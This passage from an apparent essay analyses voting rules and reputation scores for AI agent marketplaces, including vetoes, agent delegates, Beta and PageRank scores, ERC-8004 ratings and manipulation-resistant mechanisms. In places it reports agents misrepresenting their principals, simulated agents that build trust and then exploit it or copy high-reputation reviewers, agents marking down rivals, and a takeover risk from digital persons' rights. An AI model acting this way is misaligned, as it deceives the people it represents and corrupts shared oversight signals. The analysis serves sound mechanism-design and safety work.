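The economist Hervé Moulin proposed tying vetoes to group size. With three options, a group needs more than a third of the votes to remove one. With the original weights of 40 for users, 35 for operators and 25 for third parties, the users can remove Cheap and the operators can remove Careful. This leaves Fast, which seriously harms only the third parties, and they are too small a group to have a veto. With weights of 30, 25 and 45, only the third parties can remove a strategy alone, and they would remove Fast. Proportional vetoes therefore protect large minorities but not small groups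 that suffer badly.

A minimum standard prohibits certain conduct, such as an agent deleting a stranger's data without permission, regardless of how many people object. People can still vote on where to set a numerical limit. Suppose the 25 third parties would allow 1 serious mistake per 10,000 tasks, the users 20 and the operators 50. The median is 20, and it would stay at 20 if the operators exaggerated and asked for 500, whereas the mean would rise from about 26 to 183.

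The best argument for fixed limits is that some losses are too large or too permanent to trade against other people's convenience. Democracies use constitutions for similar reasons. In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) proposes a political system where everybody votes through an AI agent, and argues that the system would also need basic principles that a passing majority cannot easily change.

The first objection is that people may act out of self-interest. If a strict standard excludes Fast, Careful gets all the work, so Careful's owner has a strong reason to lobby for that standard whether or not it makes anyone safer. A group with a veto could also demand payment for not using it.

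Personal vetoes can even conflict with what everybody wants. Amartya Sen proved this in 1970, and the result is known as the liberal paradox. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* explains it with two people and a controversial book. Suppose instead that a platform has two owners and one licence for an aggressive negotiating agent. The cautious owner would most like nobody to run the agent, but would rather run it herself than leave it to the bold owner. The bold owner would most like the cautious owner to run it, would otherwise run it himself, and least wants it to go unused.

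Suppose a cautious owner and a bold owner may each decide whether to run an agent. The cautious owner would rather nobody ran it than run it personally, while the bold owner would rather run it than have nobody run it. Both would rather the cautious owner ran it than the bold one. If the collective ranking respects all three preferences, every outcome ranks below another. This happens because the owners have preferences about what other people do, and third parties' preferences about agents are nearly always of that kind.

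I think these objections favour a short list of standards over giving groups vetoes. A standard against a particular harm can be based on evidence about that harm, and the platform can leave everything else to the vote.

### An AI system as a voting rule

Stakeholders can also influence how a single AI system behaves. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, model the system itself as a social choice function:

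f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y

Here X is the input, each P is what one stakeholder or group wants, and Y is the output. The paper's example is a chatbot that helps school pupils find university courses. The education authorities want it to cover both public and private institutions, parents' associations want it to mention scholarships and admission requirements, and eight institutions each want it to promote their own courses. When a pupil asks what to study if they like video games, the answer favours some stakeholders over others. For an agent platform, X could be the list of strategies and Y the share of the work each strategy gets.

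Social choice theory supplies tests for such a system, though some are less useful than they look. *Anonymity*, for example, requires the system to treat all stakeholders alike. This rules out giving extra weight to people who suffer more, and a system that ignores everyone still meets the requirement.

*Participation* is a more demanding requirement: nobody should get a worse result by stating their preferences than by staying silent. A system could fail this requirement by using what people say about themselves for its owner's purposes. In the running example, the maximal lottery meets it for the third parties, because without their votes Fast would get all the work. But extra weight can still hurt them, as when the platform raised their weight from 25 to 45 and their average utility fell from −1.0 to −1.6.

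*Pareto efficiency* requires that the system never choose an output if another is better for at least one stakeholder and worse for none. This is a weak requirement, since an output can meet it while being excellent for one stakeholder and terrible for the rest.

No real AI system will pass such tests every time, so Bachmann and colleagues suggest counting how often it fails. An evaluator could run the system with and without the stakeholders' input and check whether the stakeholders would have preferred the version that ignored them. They also want evaluators to look at long series of decisions, in which a group with 25% of the weight should influence about 25% of the decisions, even if it loses most individual votes. A platform that chooses one strategy each month could balance influence across months in this way instead of dividing the work every month.

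Bachmann and colleagues' model is a framework that they have not yet tried on a real system. They also leave open who the stakeholders are. They argue that questions about weights should be settled democratically, for example by a deliberative council with expert advisers, but someone would still have to choose the council.

### Manipulating the electorate

Baum considers that problem unavoidable. Before anyone can vote, a system's designers must decide who has standing, how to measure their values, and how to combine them. They can't derive these decisions from society's combined values, because the combined values depend on the decisions. Each decision therefore gives somebody an opportunity to influence the result. The table lists Baum's examples of such influence next to their equivalents on an agent platform.

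| Decision | Baum's examples | On an agent platform |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Counting only allies; killing rivals | Counting only account holders; creating thousands of AI voters |
| Measurement | Asking loaded questions; forcing rivals to assimilate | Asking about speed but not about mistakes |
| Aggregation | Gerrymandering | Listing the operators as two groups |

Some of these manipulations require no dishonesty. Several definitions of the electorate are defensible, and a designer can work out which one favours the strategy they prefer and then give respectable reasons for choosing that definition. Baum compares the result to a sham election that makes an authoritarian government look legitimate.

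Baum's definition of manipulation covers anything that changes the outcome in favour of whoever does it, so it includes education and the campaign for women's suffrage. To separate good manipulation from bad, Baum suggests asking whether existing democratic law allows it, whether it improves the electorate or the counting, and whether it is right on other ethical grounds. The answers to all three questions are debatable, and a platform's managers would probably argue for the ones that favour them.

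One of Baum's proposed remedies is a hybrid system that lets people choose within limits set by another ethical theory. A platform could do this by setting minimum standards. It would also help, and take less effort, to fix the electorate and weights before knowing which strategies will enter, and to publish the result under several weightings. In the example, publishing several weightings would let voters see that the choice between Fast and Careful depends on whether third parties have more than a third of the weight.

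### Votes for agents

So far, the electorate hasn't included the agents themselves. Some philosophers think this could one day be unjust. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes Emma, a hypothetical AI with a mind much like an adult human's, who lives under laws and economic rules but can't vote, own property or sign contracts. The paper argues that this plausibly wrongs her. *Artificial Persons* goes further, arguing that an AI wouldn't need to be conscious to count as a citizen, as long as it could understand and act on principles of justice and pursue its own idea of a good life. Current systems don't meet this standard, according to the paper.

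Copying makes such votes hard to count. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) describes a "fission-fusion monster", an AI that can divide and merge at will. If every copy gets a vote, the AI can divide before an election and merge again afterwards. On the example platform, Cheap loses to Careful by 35 votes to 65 but beats Fast. By adding only 31 agents that rank Cheap first, Cheap's owner would give it a 66 to 65 win over Careful, and it would still beat Fast.

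*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) concludes that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change one person, one vote or regulate the production of such minds. It suggests that closely related copies might share rights and responsibilities. A platform could apply this by giving one vote to each family of copies, however large. That works for exact copies but gets harder when copies have different experiences and start to disagree. The platform would also need to know which agents are related. Owners would have a reason to hide this, so the platform would need the same defences as it does against false identities.

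Adding up utilities instead of counting votes wouldn't solve the problem. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) discuss digital minds that could have superhumanly strong claims to resources. If one agent really gained a thousand times as much from each task as a person did, a simple sum would give it priority over hundreds of people.

Rights other than voting can also protect an AI's interests. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) presents a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and bring legal claims, but warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people legitimate power. Letting agents vote on which agents survive would carry that risk especially directly, because they would be choosing their own successors.

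For now, the practical case against giving agents votes is strong. An owner decides how many agents to start and what instructions they get, so giving each agent a vote in effect gives its owner an extra vote.

### Voting through agents

People could still use agents to cast their own votes. Few users will want to compare strategies every week, and third parties may not know there is a vote. Lavi proposes giving each citizen exactly one agent as a political delegate, with the citizen able to take over at any time. The vote would belong to the person, so starting more agents would bring no advantage. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) makes a similar proposal for investors, whose fund managers often vote on their behalf without asking what they want.

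Such agents can misrepresent their principals, the people they act for, as Anthropic's book-swapping experiment showed. Mistakes in the same direction do more damage than independent ones. Suppose 40% of the agents in every group ignore their principals and submit the model's default ranking of Careful, then Fast, then Cheap. Careful then beats Fast by 10 votes and Cheap by 58. The cycle disappears, and the company that trained the model has in effect cast 40 votes, a problem that adding more voters wouldn't fix.

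*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this kind of error from a real website, where agents interview people, remember their views and later join discussions without them. The agents write opinions, propose joint statements and rank them, and Schulze's method picks the winner. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, opinions within a discussion averaged 0.745 when agents wrote them from memory and 0.649 when agents had first interviewed their users on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase.

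Agents with longer notes about their users weren't more distinctive, and neither were agents that people ran on their own systems with other models. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who sit through an interview may already have more unusual views. Still, the simplest explanation is that agents fill the gaps in what they know about their users with the model's default answers.

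*Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Chen, Huang and Luo, 2025) presents a mathematical model with the same feature. Each agent's position is a weighted average of its principal's true preference and the model's default, and the more the principal tells the agent, the more their preference counts. Suppose two colleagues want 10 and 4 on some scale, the default is 0, and each has told their agent enough for their preference to count for half. The agents report 5 and 2, so the joint decision, which is the average, is 3.5 instead of 7.

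Telling an agent more about their preferences takes effort, so people in the model choose strategically how much to tell it. Those with similar views rely on each other to make the effort, while those with conflicting views tell their agents more to stop the decision moving away from them. The group's decision is never closer to its members' preferences than if they had all taken part directly. Agents can still be worthwhile when direct participation takes a lot of time.

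An agent could learn people's preferences from their past choices instead of their statements. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared the two and found that choices conveyed preferences at least as well as statements for about three quarters of its subjects. Many subjects misjudged which agent would serve them better. But past choices can reflect habit or tiredness. Third parties also have no history of choosing agents, so a platform that relied on such data would represent its customers well but leave third parties out again.

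People might also hand their votes to someone else's agent. In *liquid democracy*, voters can pass their vote to anyone they trust, who can pass it on again. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) warns that a single capable agent could collect many votes this way. It also cites experiments in which people delegated two to three times as often as theory predicted, and the group did worse than if everyone had voted. A limit on how many votes one agent may hold would help if it also applied to the combined votes of all agents running the same model, since they are likely to make the same mistakes.

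As a safeguard, Habermolt lets users check and correct what their agents do at any time, and sends them a weekly email about one action that may have misrepresented them. But only 8 of the 91 users whose Habermolt-hosted agents had submitted opinions ever revised one. Corrections apply only to future discussions, so old mistakes stay in the count unless the user finds each one. A platform that wants to know what people think of its agents would probably do better to interview a random sample of users, operators and third parties on that one question than to give everyone an agent and hope they supervise it.

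## How ratings become a reputation score

Most marketplaces show a score based on how earlier customers rated each agent, so a buyer choosing between two agents for a job today doesn't have to wait for a vote on their strategies. The simplest score is the share of good ratings, but it ranks an agent whose only rating is good (100%) above an agent with 99 good ratings and one bad one (99%).

### The Beta score

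The *Beta score*, which Jøsang and Ismail proposed in 2002, fixes this by adding one imaginary good rating and one imaginary bad rating to every record:

score = (good + 1) ÷ (good + bad + 2)

| Good ratings | Bad ratings | Share good | Beta score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.67 |
| 9 | 1 | 90% | 0.83 |
| 90 | 10 | 90% | 0.89 |
| 99 | 1 | 99% | 0.98 |

The formula assumes that, before any ratings arrive, every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The score is the success rate a buyer should expect given the ratings. After 9 good ratings and 1 bad one, there is a 95% probability that the agent's true success rate is between 59% and 98%. After 90 good and 10 bad, the range narrows to 82% to 94%.

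The score alone doesn't show how wide that range is. An agent with 84 good ratings and 16 bad ones also scores 0.83, but a buyer can be much surer of that score than of the one based on ten ratings. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) therefore describes a reputation with two numbers, its *level* (how good the ratings are) and its *maturity* (how much evidence supports them).

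Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, built a service called Cairn that reports both. Agents look up a tool, a data source or another agent in Cairn before using it, and rate it afterwards. Cairn calculates a confidence level from the number of ratings, n, and pulls the score towards 0.5 when confidence is low:

confidence = n ÷ (n + 3)

public score = confidence × Beta score + (1 − confidence) × 0.5

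An agent with 9 good ratings and 1 bad one has a confidence of 0.77 and a public score of 0.76. With 90 good ratings and 10 bad ones, its confidence is 0.97 and its score is 0.88. One terrible rating lowers a new agent's score only from 0.50 to 0.46. An agent with no ratings has a score of 0.50, but its confidence of zero lets buyers distinguish it from an agent with a long, mediocre record.

### Discounting old ratings

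Old ratings can mislead buyers if an agent's strategy has changed. Suppose an agent has 90 good ratings and 10 bad ones, then fails 20 jobs in a row. Its Beta score is still 0.75. If the old ratings had lost seven eighths of their weight by then, the score would be 0.36.

Cairn halves each rating's weight every three days. If all 100 ratings in the earlier example had arrived today, then without new ratings the agent's public score would fall from 0.88 to 0.78 after nine days and to 0.50 after a month.

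*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) uses a gentler version for agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base. It shrinks the imaginary ratings along with the real ones, so an inactive agent's score stays the same but becomes easier to change. At Johnson's rate of decay, the agent with 90 good ratings and 10 bad ones would still score 0.89 after 300 rounds of inactivity. A single bad rating would then lower its score to 0.75, compared with 0.88 if the old ratings had kept their full weight.

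Fast decay quickly pulls scores back towards 0.5, so a good specialist that gets one job a month sees its score fall between jobs, and a bad agent can recover by waiting. Chard and colleagues simulated agents that behaved well for a while and then gave only wrong answers. Cairn detected 95% of them during the simulation, but as the evidence against them faded, other agents began to use them again and Cairn had to detect them again.

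### Ratings from well-regarded raters

The Beta score counts every rater equally. *PageRank*, which Google developed to rank web pages, gives more weight to votes from voters who are themselves highly ranked. On an agent platform, a vote could be one agent's endorsement of another. Altman and Tennenholtz (2008), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Ranking Systems*, give the equation in matrix form. For a single agent it becomes:

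score = d + (1 − d) × (sum over its supporters of supporter's score ÷ number of votes that supporter casts)

One way to understand the equation is to imagine a visitor who moves from agent to agent. At each step, the visitor usually follows a random vote cast by the current agent, but with probability d jumps to a random agent instead. An agent's score is proportional to the time the visitor spends at that agent.

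Suppose five agents cast one vote each, and d is 0.2. A and B vote for C, C votes for E, and D and E vote for each other. A and B have no supporters, so each scores 0.2. C scores 0.2 + 0.8 × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.52. D and E depend on each other:

D = 0.2 + 0.8 × E

E = 0.2 + 0.8 × (0.52 + D)

Putting the first equation into the second gives E = 0.776 + 0.64 × E, so E scores 0.776 ÷ 0.36, or 2.16, and D scores 1.92.

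| Agent | Supporters | Votes | PageRank score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | nobody | 0 | 0.20 |
| B | nobody | 0 | 0.20 |
| C | A and B | 2 | 0.52 |
| D | E | 1 | 1.92 |
| E | C and D | 2 | 2.16 |

Counting votes puts C level with E and above D. PageRank puts D far above C because it gives more weight to one vote from E than to two from agents that nobody supports. However, D and E get much of their scores from each other, and two colluding agents could do the same.

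### Altman and Tennenholtz's theorem

Altman and Tennenholtz asked whether any ranking system can meet two reasonable requirements when the agents being ranked are also the voters:

- *Transitivity.* An agent with better-regarded supporters ranks higher. More exactly, suppose each of X's supporters can be paired with a different supporter of Y who ranks at least as high. Then Y must rank at least as high as X. If one of Y's supporters ranks strictly higher than its partner, or Y has a supporter left over, Y must rank above X.
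- *Ranked independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The order of two agents depends only on how their supporters rank relative to each other. The supporters' names, the size of their scores and votes elsewhere in the network make no difference.

They proved that no ranking system can always meet both, because the voters are also the candidates. Arrow's theorem isn't the cause, since each voter here only divides the others into those it supports and those it doesn't, and Arrow's conflict doesn't arise with such ballots.

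The proof compares two groups of four agents, P, Q, R and S. Only S's supporters differ between the groups.

| Agent | Supporters in the first group | Supporters in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| P | R and S | R and S |
| Q | R and S | R and S |
| R | P and Q | P and Q |
| S | nobody | P, Q and R |

In the first group, S ranks last because it has no supporters, and P and Q tie because they have the same supporters, R and S. Suppose R ranked no higher than P and Q. P's supporters are S, which ranks below P, and R, which would rank no higher than Q. R's supporters are P and Q, so R would have the higher-ranked supporters and would have to rank above P. This contradicts the assumption, so R must rank above P and Q.

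In the second group, P and Q tie again. P and Q support R, while P, Q and R all support S, so S ranks above R. S must also rank above P and Q. If it didn't, P and Q would rank at least as high as R and S, P's two supporters. S would then have two supporters ranked at least as high as P's, plus a third, so it would have to rank above P, which is a contradiction.

If R ranked at least as high as P and Q, then P's supporters (R and S) would be better regarded than R's supporters (P and Q). P would then have to rank above R, which is another contradiction, so R must rank below P and Q.

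| | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | S | P and Q | R |
| Second group | R | P and Q | S |

In both groups, P has one supporter ranked at the top and one at the bottom, while R has two ranked in the middle. Ranked independence therefore requires the same order of P and R in both groups. But transitivity ranks R above P in one group and P above R in the other.

PageRank satisfies only a weaker form of transitivity, which applies when the paired supporters cast equally many votes. PageRank gives R a score of 0.94 and P a score of 0.93 in the second group, with d at 0.2, even though P's supporters rank higher. R votes for three agents, so each of its votes is worth less. Altman and Tennenholtz show that the weaker form also conflicts with ranked independence once there are five agents. The conflict remains even if every agent casts exactly one vote, or if buyers rate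 only sellers and sellers only buyers.

A score that gives more weight to higher-ranked supporters therefore can't follow one fixed local rule, such as "two average supporters beat one excellent and one poor one". It must use the whole network, as PageRank does by calculating all the scores together. This makes such scores harder to explain. If an agent drops below a rival, its owner may find that neither agent's supporters have changed and that a vote between two other agents caused the drop.

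The first of Altman and Tennenholtz's two positive results is a system that ranks agents by their number of votes and breaks ties by comparing their strongest supporters. In the five-agent example, it ranks E first, then C, then D, with A and B last. The system satisfies ranked independence and a milder form of transitivity, in which Y must rank strictly above X only if X's supporters can be paired one-to-one with strictly higher-ranked supporters of Y.

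Their second result is that counting votes is the only system that satisfies ranked independence, ensures an extra vote always helps, and ignores who cast which vote. So a platform that finds PageRank too opaque has few alternatives if it wants a simple rule based on supporters alone.

### Seven types of agent

Johnson combined the Beta score with *EigenTrust*, a relative of PageRank. EigenTrust imagines a visitor who follows positive ratings between agents and jumps back to agents the administrators already trust, rather than to random ones. A reviewer's voting weight is an average of the two scores, kept within upper and lower limits.

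Johnson tested the system in a simulation where 100 agents reviewed 1,000 proposed entries for a knowledge base over 500 rounds. Half of the entries were good, 30% were mediocre and 20% were bad. Five reviewers voted on each entry. The agents were simple programs, not language models, and came in seven types.

| Type | Behaviour | Share, moderate threat | Share, high threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Votes according to quality | 40% | 25% |
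| Lazy | Approves everything | 15% | 10% |
| Malicious | Manipulates votes | 10% | 20% |
| Broken | Fails intermittently | 10% | 10% |
| Strategic | Games the system within the rules | 10% | 15% |
| Sycophant | Copies the reviewer with the best reputation | 10% | 10% |
| Adaptive | Builds trust, then exploits it | 5% | 10% |

The next table gives the share of accepted entries that were good, averaged over 30 runs.

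| System | Moderate threat | High threat |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 82.6% | 80.7% |
| Full system without reputation weights | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| Full system without hidden votes | 74.4% | 72.1% |
| Simple majority vote | 79.1% | 74.0% |
| Accepting everything | 50.9% | 43.0% |

Reputation weights added 3.2 percentage points under moderate threat and 6.9 under high threat. Hiding the votes until everyone had voted added more, 8.2 and 8.6 points, because it stopped the sycophants from copying. A discussion phase before the vote made no significant difference, although the simulation represented it only as a boost to reviewers' accuracy. The system also penalizes misconduct, but no agent triggered a penalty.

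The gains from reputation depend partly on how Johnson's system decides who reviewed well. It raises a reviewer's score for agreeing with the weighted majority, whether or not that majority is right. The simulation flipped 15% of these signals at random and penalised reviewers who had approved entries that were later withdrawn. Even so, a reviewer who is right when most others are wrong loses reputation. Johnson acknowledges that the argument that honest reviewers gain influence is circular, because it assumes they already have most of the weight. Shared mistakes among agents that run the same model would make this problem worse.

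Johnson also replayed 202,315 real ratings of 1,670 Community Notes, which users of the social network X write to correct or add context to posts, and compared the results with X's own decisions on whether each note was helpful. The full system matched X's decision 98.9% of the time, and a simple majority vote matched it 99.1% of the time. The full system did better on notes with 5 to 15 ratings (99.5% versus 98.0%) and worse on notes with more than 200 (95.0% versus 98.2%). Weighting raters by reputation may therefore help most when ratings are scarce, but the lead on notes with few ratings amounts to about three notes out of 198.

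### Why one number can mislead

All these scores treat an agent as equally good at everything. Chishti and Oyinloye describe two imaginary agents competing to audit a financial program holding $10 million. Alpha has done 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate, according to automated tests. Beta has done 50 debugging jobs with 88% success and 30 security audits with 85% success, according to expert reviewers.

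If the platform pools all the work done by agents Alpha and Beta, Alpha has a Beta reputation score of 0.92 and agent Beta has 0.86, so Alpha gets the audit. If the platform counts only security audits that experts have checked, agent Beta scores 0.83 and Alpha scores 0.50, the default for an agent with no record, so Beta gets the audit.

The proposed framework AgentReputation keeps a separate *reputation card* for each kind of work an agent does. Each card records how often the agent succeeded, how recently, and how rigorous the checks were. Expert review counts for more than automated tests, which count for more than a scan of the code. Even after ten audits, an agent's security card would be weak if only automated scanners had checked its work. The platform could then reject the agent or ask it for a larger deposit.

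Separate cards leave less evidence for each score. An agent with 90 good ratings and 10 bad ones has a Beta score of 0.89, but if they were spread evenly across ten kinds of work, the score on each card would be only 0.83. New agents would need a record in every field they entered. Chishti and Oyinloye haven't tested the framework, and they don't say how to measure a check's rigour. The right number of cards probably depends on how well skill in one kind of work carries over to another, which a platform could estimate from its own records.

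*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes replacing the single score with a portfolio of signed credentials. For example, an industry body might certify that an agent can translate legal documents, and a buyer's agent would search for that credential. The paper distinguishes *reputation*, an agent's public record, from *trust*, each buyer's private judgement of whether that record is good enough for a particular job. A buyer could therefore trust an agent to translate a menu but not a contract.

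Credentials also help with the problem that an agent can raise its plain success rate by accepting only easy jobs. But a credential is only as reliable as its issuer, so buyers would need to know which issuers to trust. If they judged issuers by who vouches for them, they would again need something like PageRank. This proposal is untested too.

### Community memory in practice

Chard and colleagues tested Cairn in three ways. In simulations with unreliable agents and mostly honest raters, its scores came within 0.017 of the agents' true success rates on average, but accuracy collapsed when dishonest raters approached a majority.

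The simulations also showed that how a platform uses scores affects their quality. Chard and colleagues measured how well Cairn identified lying agents, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Cairn scored 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured high scorers. It scored 0.07 when agents refused partners below a fixed score, because low-rated agents got no more work and so no more ratings. A platform that wants reliable scores should therefore keep giving a few low-risk jobs to agents with poor ratings or few ratings.

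The second test used 894 real tasks from Cairn's records to check whether searching with a task's description would find the right tool or data source. The one the original agent had used was among the top five results 65% of the time, but only 34% of the time when its ratings were mostly bad. An agent searching Cairn for a tool might therefore never see the warnings about a bad one.

Chard and colleagues ran the third test on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A language model rated three comments from each of 5,000 active agents. The average rating was above 0.65 for 73% of the agents and below 0.35 for 10%. Moltbook's own reputation points, called karma, had almost no relationship to these ratings. Median karma was 117 for the low-rated agents and 116 for the high-rated ones.

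Karma seems to measure popularity rather than quality. A second language model's ratings correlated with the first's at 0.85, but nobody compared either set with human ratings. Comment ratings are also weak evidence of how well an agent would do a paid job.

### ERC-8004

ERC-8004, the proposed standard behind the agent registries on Ethereum, leaves scoring to others. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, divide it into three registries:

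- The *Identity Registry* gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services.
- The *Reputation Registry* makes ratings publicly available.
- The *Validation Registry* records independent checks, for example by someone who repeats the job.

In a later version of Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, an agent's description file can also list the kinds of evidence the agent supports, such as ratings, deposits or proofs from secure hardware.

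De Rossi and colleagues expected separate services to calculate the scores, and some now do. Quicknode's *Reputation formula (v1.3)* gives ratings 50% of the weight, resistance to fake identities 20%, independent checks 15% and reliability 15%. Where the Validation Registry doesn't exist, the other three parts share the 15% for independent checks. An agent with 90 for ratings, 40 for resistance to fake identities and 80 for reliability would then score 76. Another service could give the same agent a score of 90 from the same ratings.

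This freedom lets each buyer use a formula that suits the job, but it only works if the ratings mean the same thing to everyone. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined about 155,000 ratings on three blockchains up to May 2026 and found that their meanings varied. A rating is a number with up to two free-text labels, and the standard doesn't fix a scale. Some numbers are scores out of 5 or 100, some are yes-or-no answers, and others are revenues in dollars.

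Even ratings with the same label can use different scales. On Ethereum, 19 ratings labelled "review" had a median of 4, but a quarter were 86 or higher, presumably because some raters were scoring out of 5 and others out of 100. Their average, 36.5, is not meaningful on either scale. Xiong and colleagues propose a public list that gives each label a unit and a range.

PageRank-style scores would also have little data to use. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* reports that agents rarely interact with each other through the registry and that the network of ratings is sparse. Independent checks can't yet make up for this, since Xiong and colleagues found no working Validation Registry on any of the three blockchains. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) leaves that registry out because it held so little data.

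Most ratings include no evidence that the rater used the agent. The 2025 draft required an agent to authorise a customer's feedback when it accepted a job. The version now in use lets anyone except the agent's owner or operator rate it. On each of the three blockchains, at least 98.7% of ratings had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, the blockchain with the most ratings, only 6.2% of raters had sent even one payment in the stablecoin USDC of the type x402 uses. Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a payment or task that others can verify, or that the registry at least show how many ratings have such evidence.

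## Getting honest votes and honest ratings

Votes and ratings can mislead if the people or agents who give them have a reason to lie. In the running example, the 25 third parties have a reason to lie under the Borda count, because Fast wins with honest ballots and is the strategy they like least. Suppose they all rank Cheap first and Careful second, although they prefer Careful.

| Strategy | Borda score, honest ballots | Borda score, third parties lie |
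|---|---|---|
| Fast | 115 | 115 |
| Cheap | 95 | 120 |
| Careful | 90 | 65 |

Cheap now wins, so the third parties get their second choice instead of their last. Only 21 of them need to lie. The operators can't use a similar trick. If they move Fast from second place to last to help Cheap, the points Fast loses go to Careful, their last choice, and Careful wins once 13 of them do this. Manipulating a Borda count therefore takes some knowledge of how other people will vote, but stakeholders who vote every month would soon have it.

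This example contradicts the claim that Lark's weighted Borda count is robust to manipulation, which Tanugula and colleagues support only with a citation.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Switching to another voting rule wouldn't solve the problem. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that if a rule picks a single winner from voters' rankings without using chance, and at least three options can win, then either one voter always decides the result or some voter can sometimes gain by lying about their ranking.

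One proof uses Arrow's theorem. It starts with a voting rule that nobody can manipulate and builds a collective ranking by comparing options in pairs. For each pair, both options move to the top of every ballot, each voter's order between them stays the same, and the option that wins under the rule ranks higher. This ranking meets all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship, so one voter must dictate it. That voter also dictates the outcome of the original rule.

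The theorem shows only that manipulation is possible, not how often it helps the manipulator or how hard it is to find. Some rules may still be much safer than others in practice.

Adding chance to a voting rule helps only a little. In 1977 Gibbard extended the result to rules that give each option a probability of winning. If nobody can gain by lying, the rule must be a random mix of simple rules, each of which either depends on a single voter's ballot or allows only two options to win. If the rule must also never choose an option that every voter ranks below the same alternative, then with three or more options the only rule left is *random dictatorship*, which draws one voter at random and chooses that voter's favourite.

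In the example, random dictatorship gives Fast 40% of the work, Cheap 35% and Careful 25%. Nobody gains by lying, but the rule ignores everything below first place, so a strategy that all 100 voters ranked second would get no work. The third parties also do badly, averaging −1.35 each with the utilities given earlier, compared with −1.0 under the maximal lottery, which voters can manipulate.

### Two options, a single scale, or money

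With only two options, a majority vote encourages honesty, because a vote for the option you like less can only help it win. A platform could therefore hold a series of two-way votes, but then people may lie in one vote to influence the next, as in the continuous process described earlier.

Voters also can't gain by lying when the options are on a single scale, everyone prefers options closer to their own ideal, and the platform chooses the median vote. The earlier vote on how many serious mistakes to allow worked this way. The operators wanted a limit above the median of 20, so they could change the result only by asking for less than 20, which would have moved it further from what they wanted.

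The median is less reliable when a platform sets two limits at once, such as one on mistakes and one on price. Taking the median of each still works if people's views on mistakes don't depend on the price. Border and Jordan proved that if those views can depend on the price even slightly, any manipulation-proof rule that respects unanimous choices is a dictatorship.

Payments offer another way out. The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism*, or VCG, asks everyone how much each option is worth to them and chooses the option with the highest total. It then charges each participant for the loss that their presence causes the others:

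payment = others' total under the option that is best for them − others' total under the chosen option

In an auction of a single item, this means that the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose the utilities in the running example are in dollars and each group bids as one. Careful wins because it has the highest total. Careful would still win without the operators, so the operators pay nothing. Without the users, Cheap would win and the other two groups would be $3 better off, so the users pay $3. Without the third parties, Fast would win and give the other two groups $57.50 instead of $27, so the third parties pay $30.50.

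Lying doesn't help. If the operators claimed that Cheap was worth $100 to them instead of $35, Cheap would win, but they would have to pay $45. Cheap is really worth only $28 more to them than Careful, so they would lose $17. However, the third parties pay the most, and they pay to avoid being harmed.

The Stanford chapter also warns that VCG is vulnerable to collusion and false identities. If all 100 people bid separately, nobody pays anything, because no one person can change the result. But if each of the 35 operators claimed that Cheap was worth $3 instead of $1, Cheap would beat Careful by $105 to $52, and the operators would still pay nothing.

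### Agents that rank their rivals

When agents rate each other, the voters are also the candidates, and each has a reason to mark down its closest rivals. People do this. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022) describes a study in which employees gave lower grades to colleagues competing for the same promotion and inflated the grades of colleagues who weren't. In a laboratory experiment, participants who addressed envelopes for a bonus undercounted each other's envelopes and, more often, marked down their quality, which is harder to check.

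In the five-agent PageRank example from the previous section, C can move from third place to first by changing its only vote. C initially scores 0.52, behind E with 2.16 and D with 1.92. If C switches its vote from E to A, one of the two agents that vote for C, most of the vote's value comes back to C. C then leads with 1.44, followed by A with 1.36 and D and E with 1.00 each. Ranking agents by the number of votes they receive doesn't prevent this either. C and E were tied with two votes each, and the same switch leaves C alone in first place.

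Altman and Tennenholtz (2007), in *Incentive Compatible Ranking Systems*, asked whether any ranking avoids this problem. Their agents care only about their own position, with a tie counting as the average of the tied places. A ranking is incentive compatible here if no agent can ever change its own position by changing its votes. They also require that everyone ties when there are no votes and that votes sometimes affect the order. They then consider three mild requirements:

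- *Monotonicity.* If everyone who votes for X also votes for Y, then Y ranks at least as high as X.
- *Positive response.* An extra vote for an agent never makes it fall behind anyone it was level with or ahead of.
- *Union.* If two groups of agents never vote for each other, ranking them together doesn't change the order within either group.

An incentive-compatible ranking can meet any one of these, but no two of them together.

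Even the rankings that meet one requirement are useless in practice. In one of Altman and Tennenholtz's examples, all agents tie unless agent A votes for agent B. If A does, B comes first, agent C comes last and everyone else ties in the middle. A is in the middle either way, so it has no reason to lie, but the ranking gives the platform almost no information.

Slightly stronger requirements conflict with honest voting even on their own. Suppose an extra vote must always break a tie. Two agents with no votes are tied, so if one votes for the other, it puts itself last and would do better not to vote. If agents value some positions much more than others, as they would on a search page where most buyers choose the first result, the only ranking rule that starts everyone level and never rewards lying is one where everyone always ties.

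### Impartial selection

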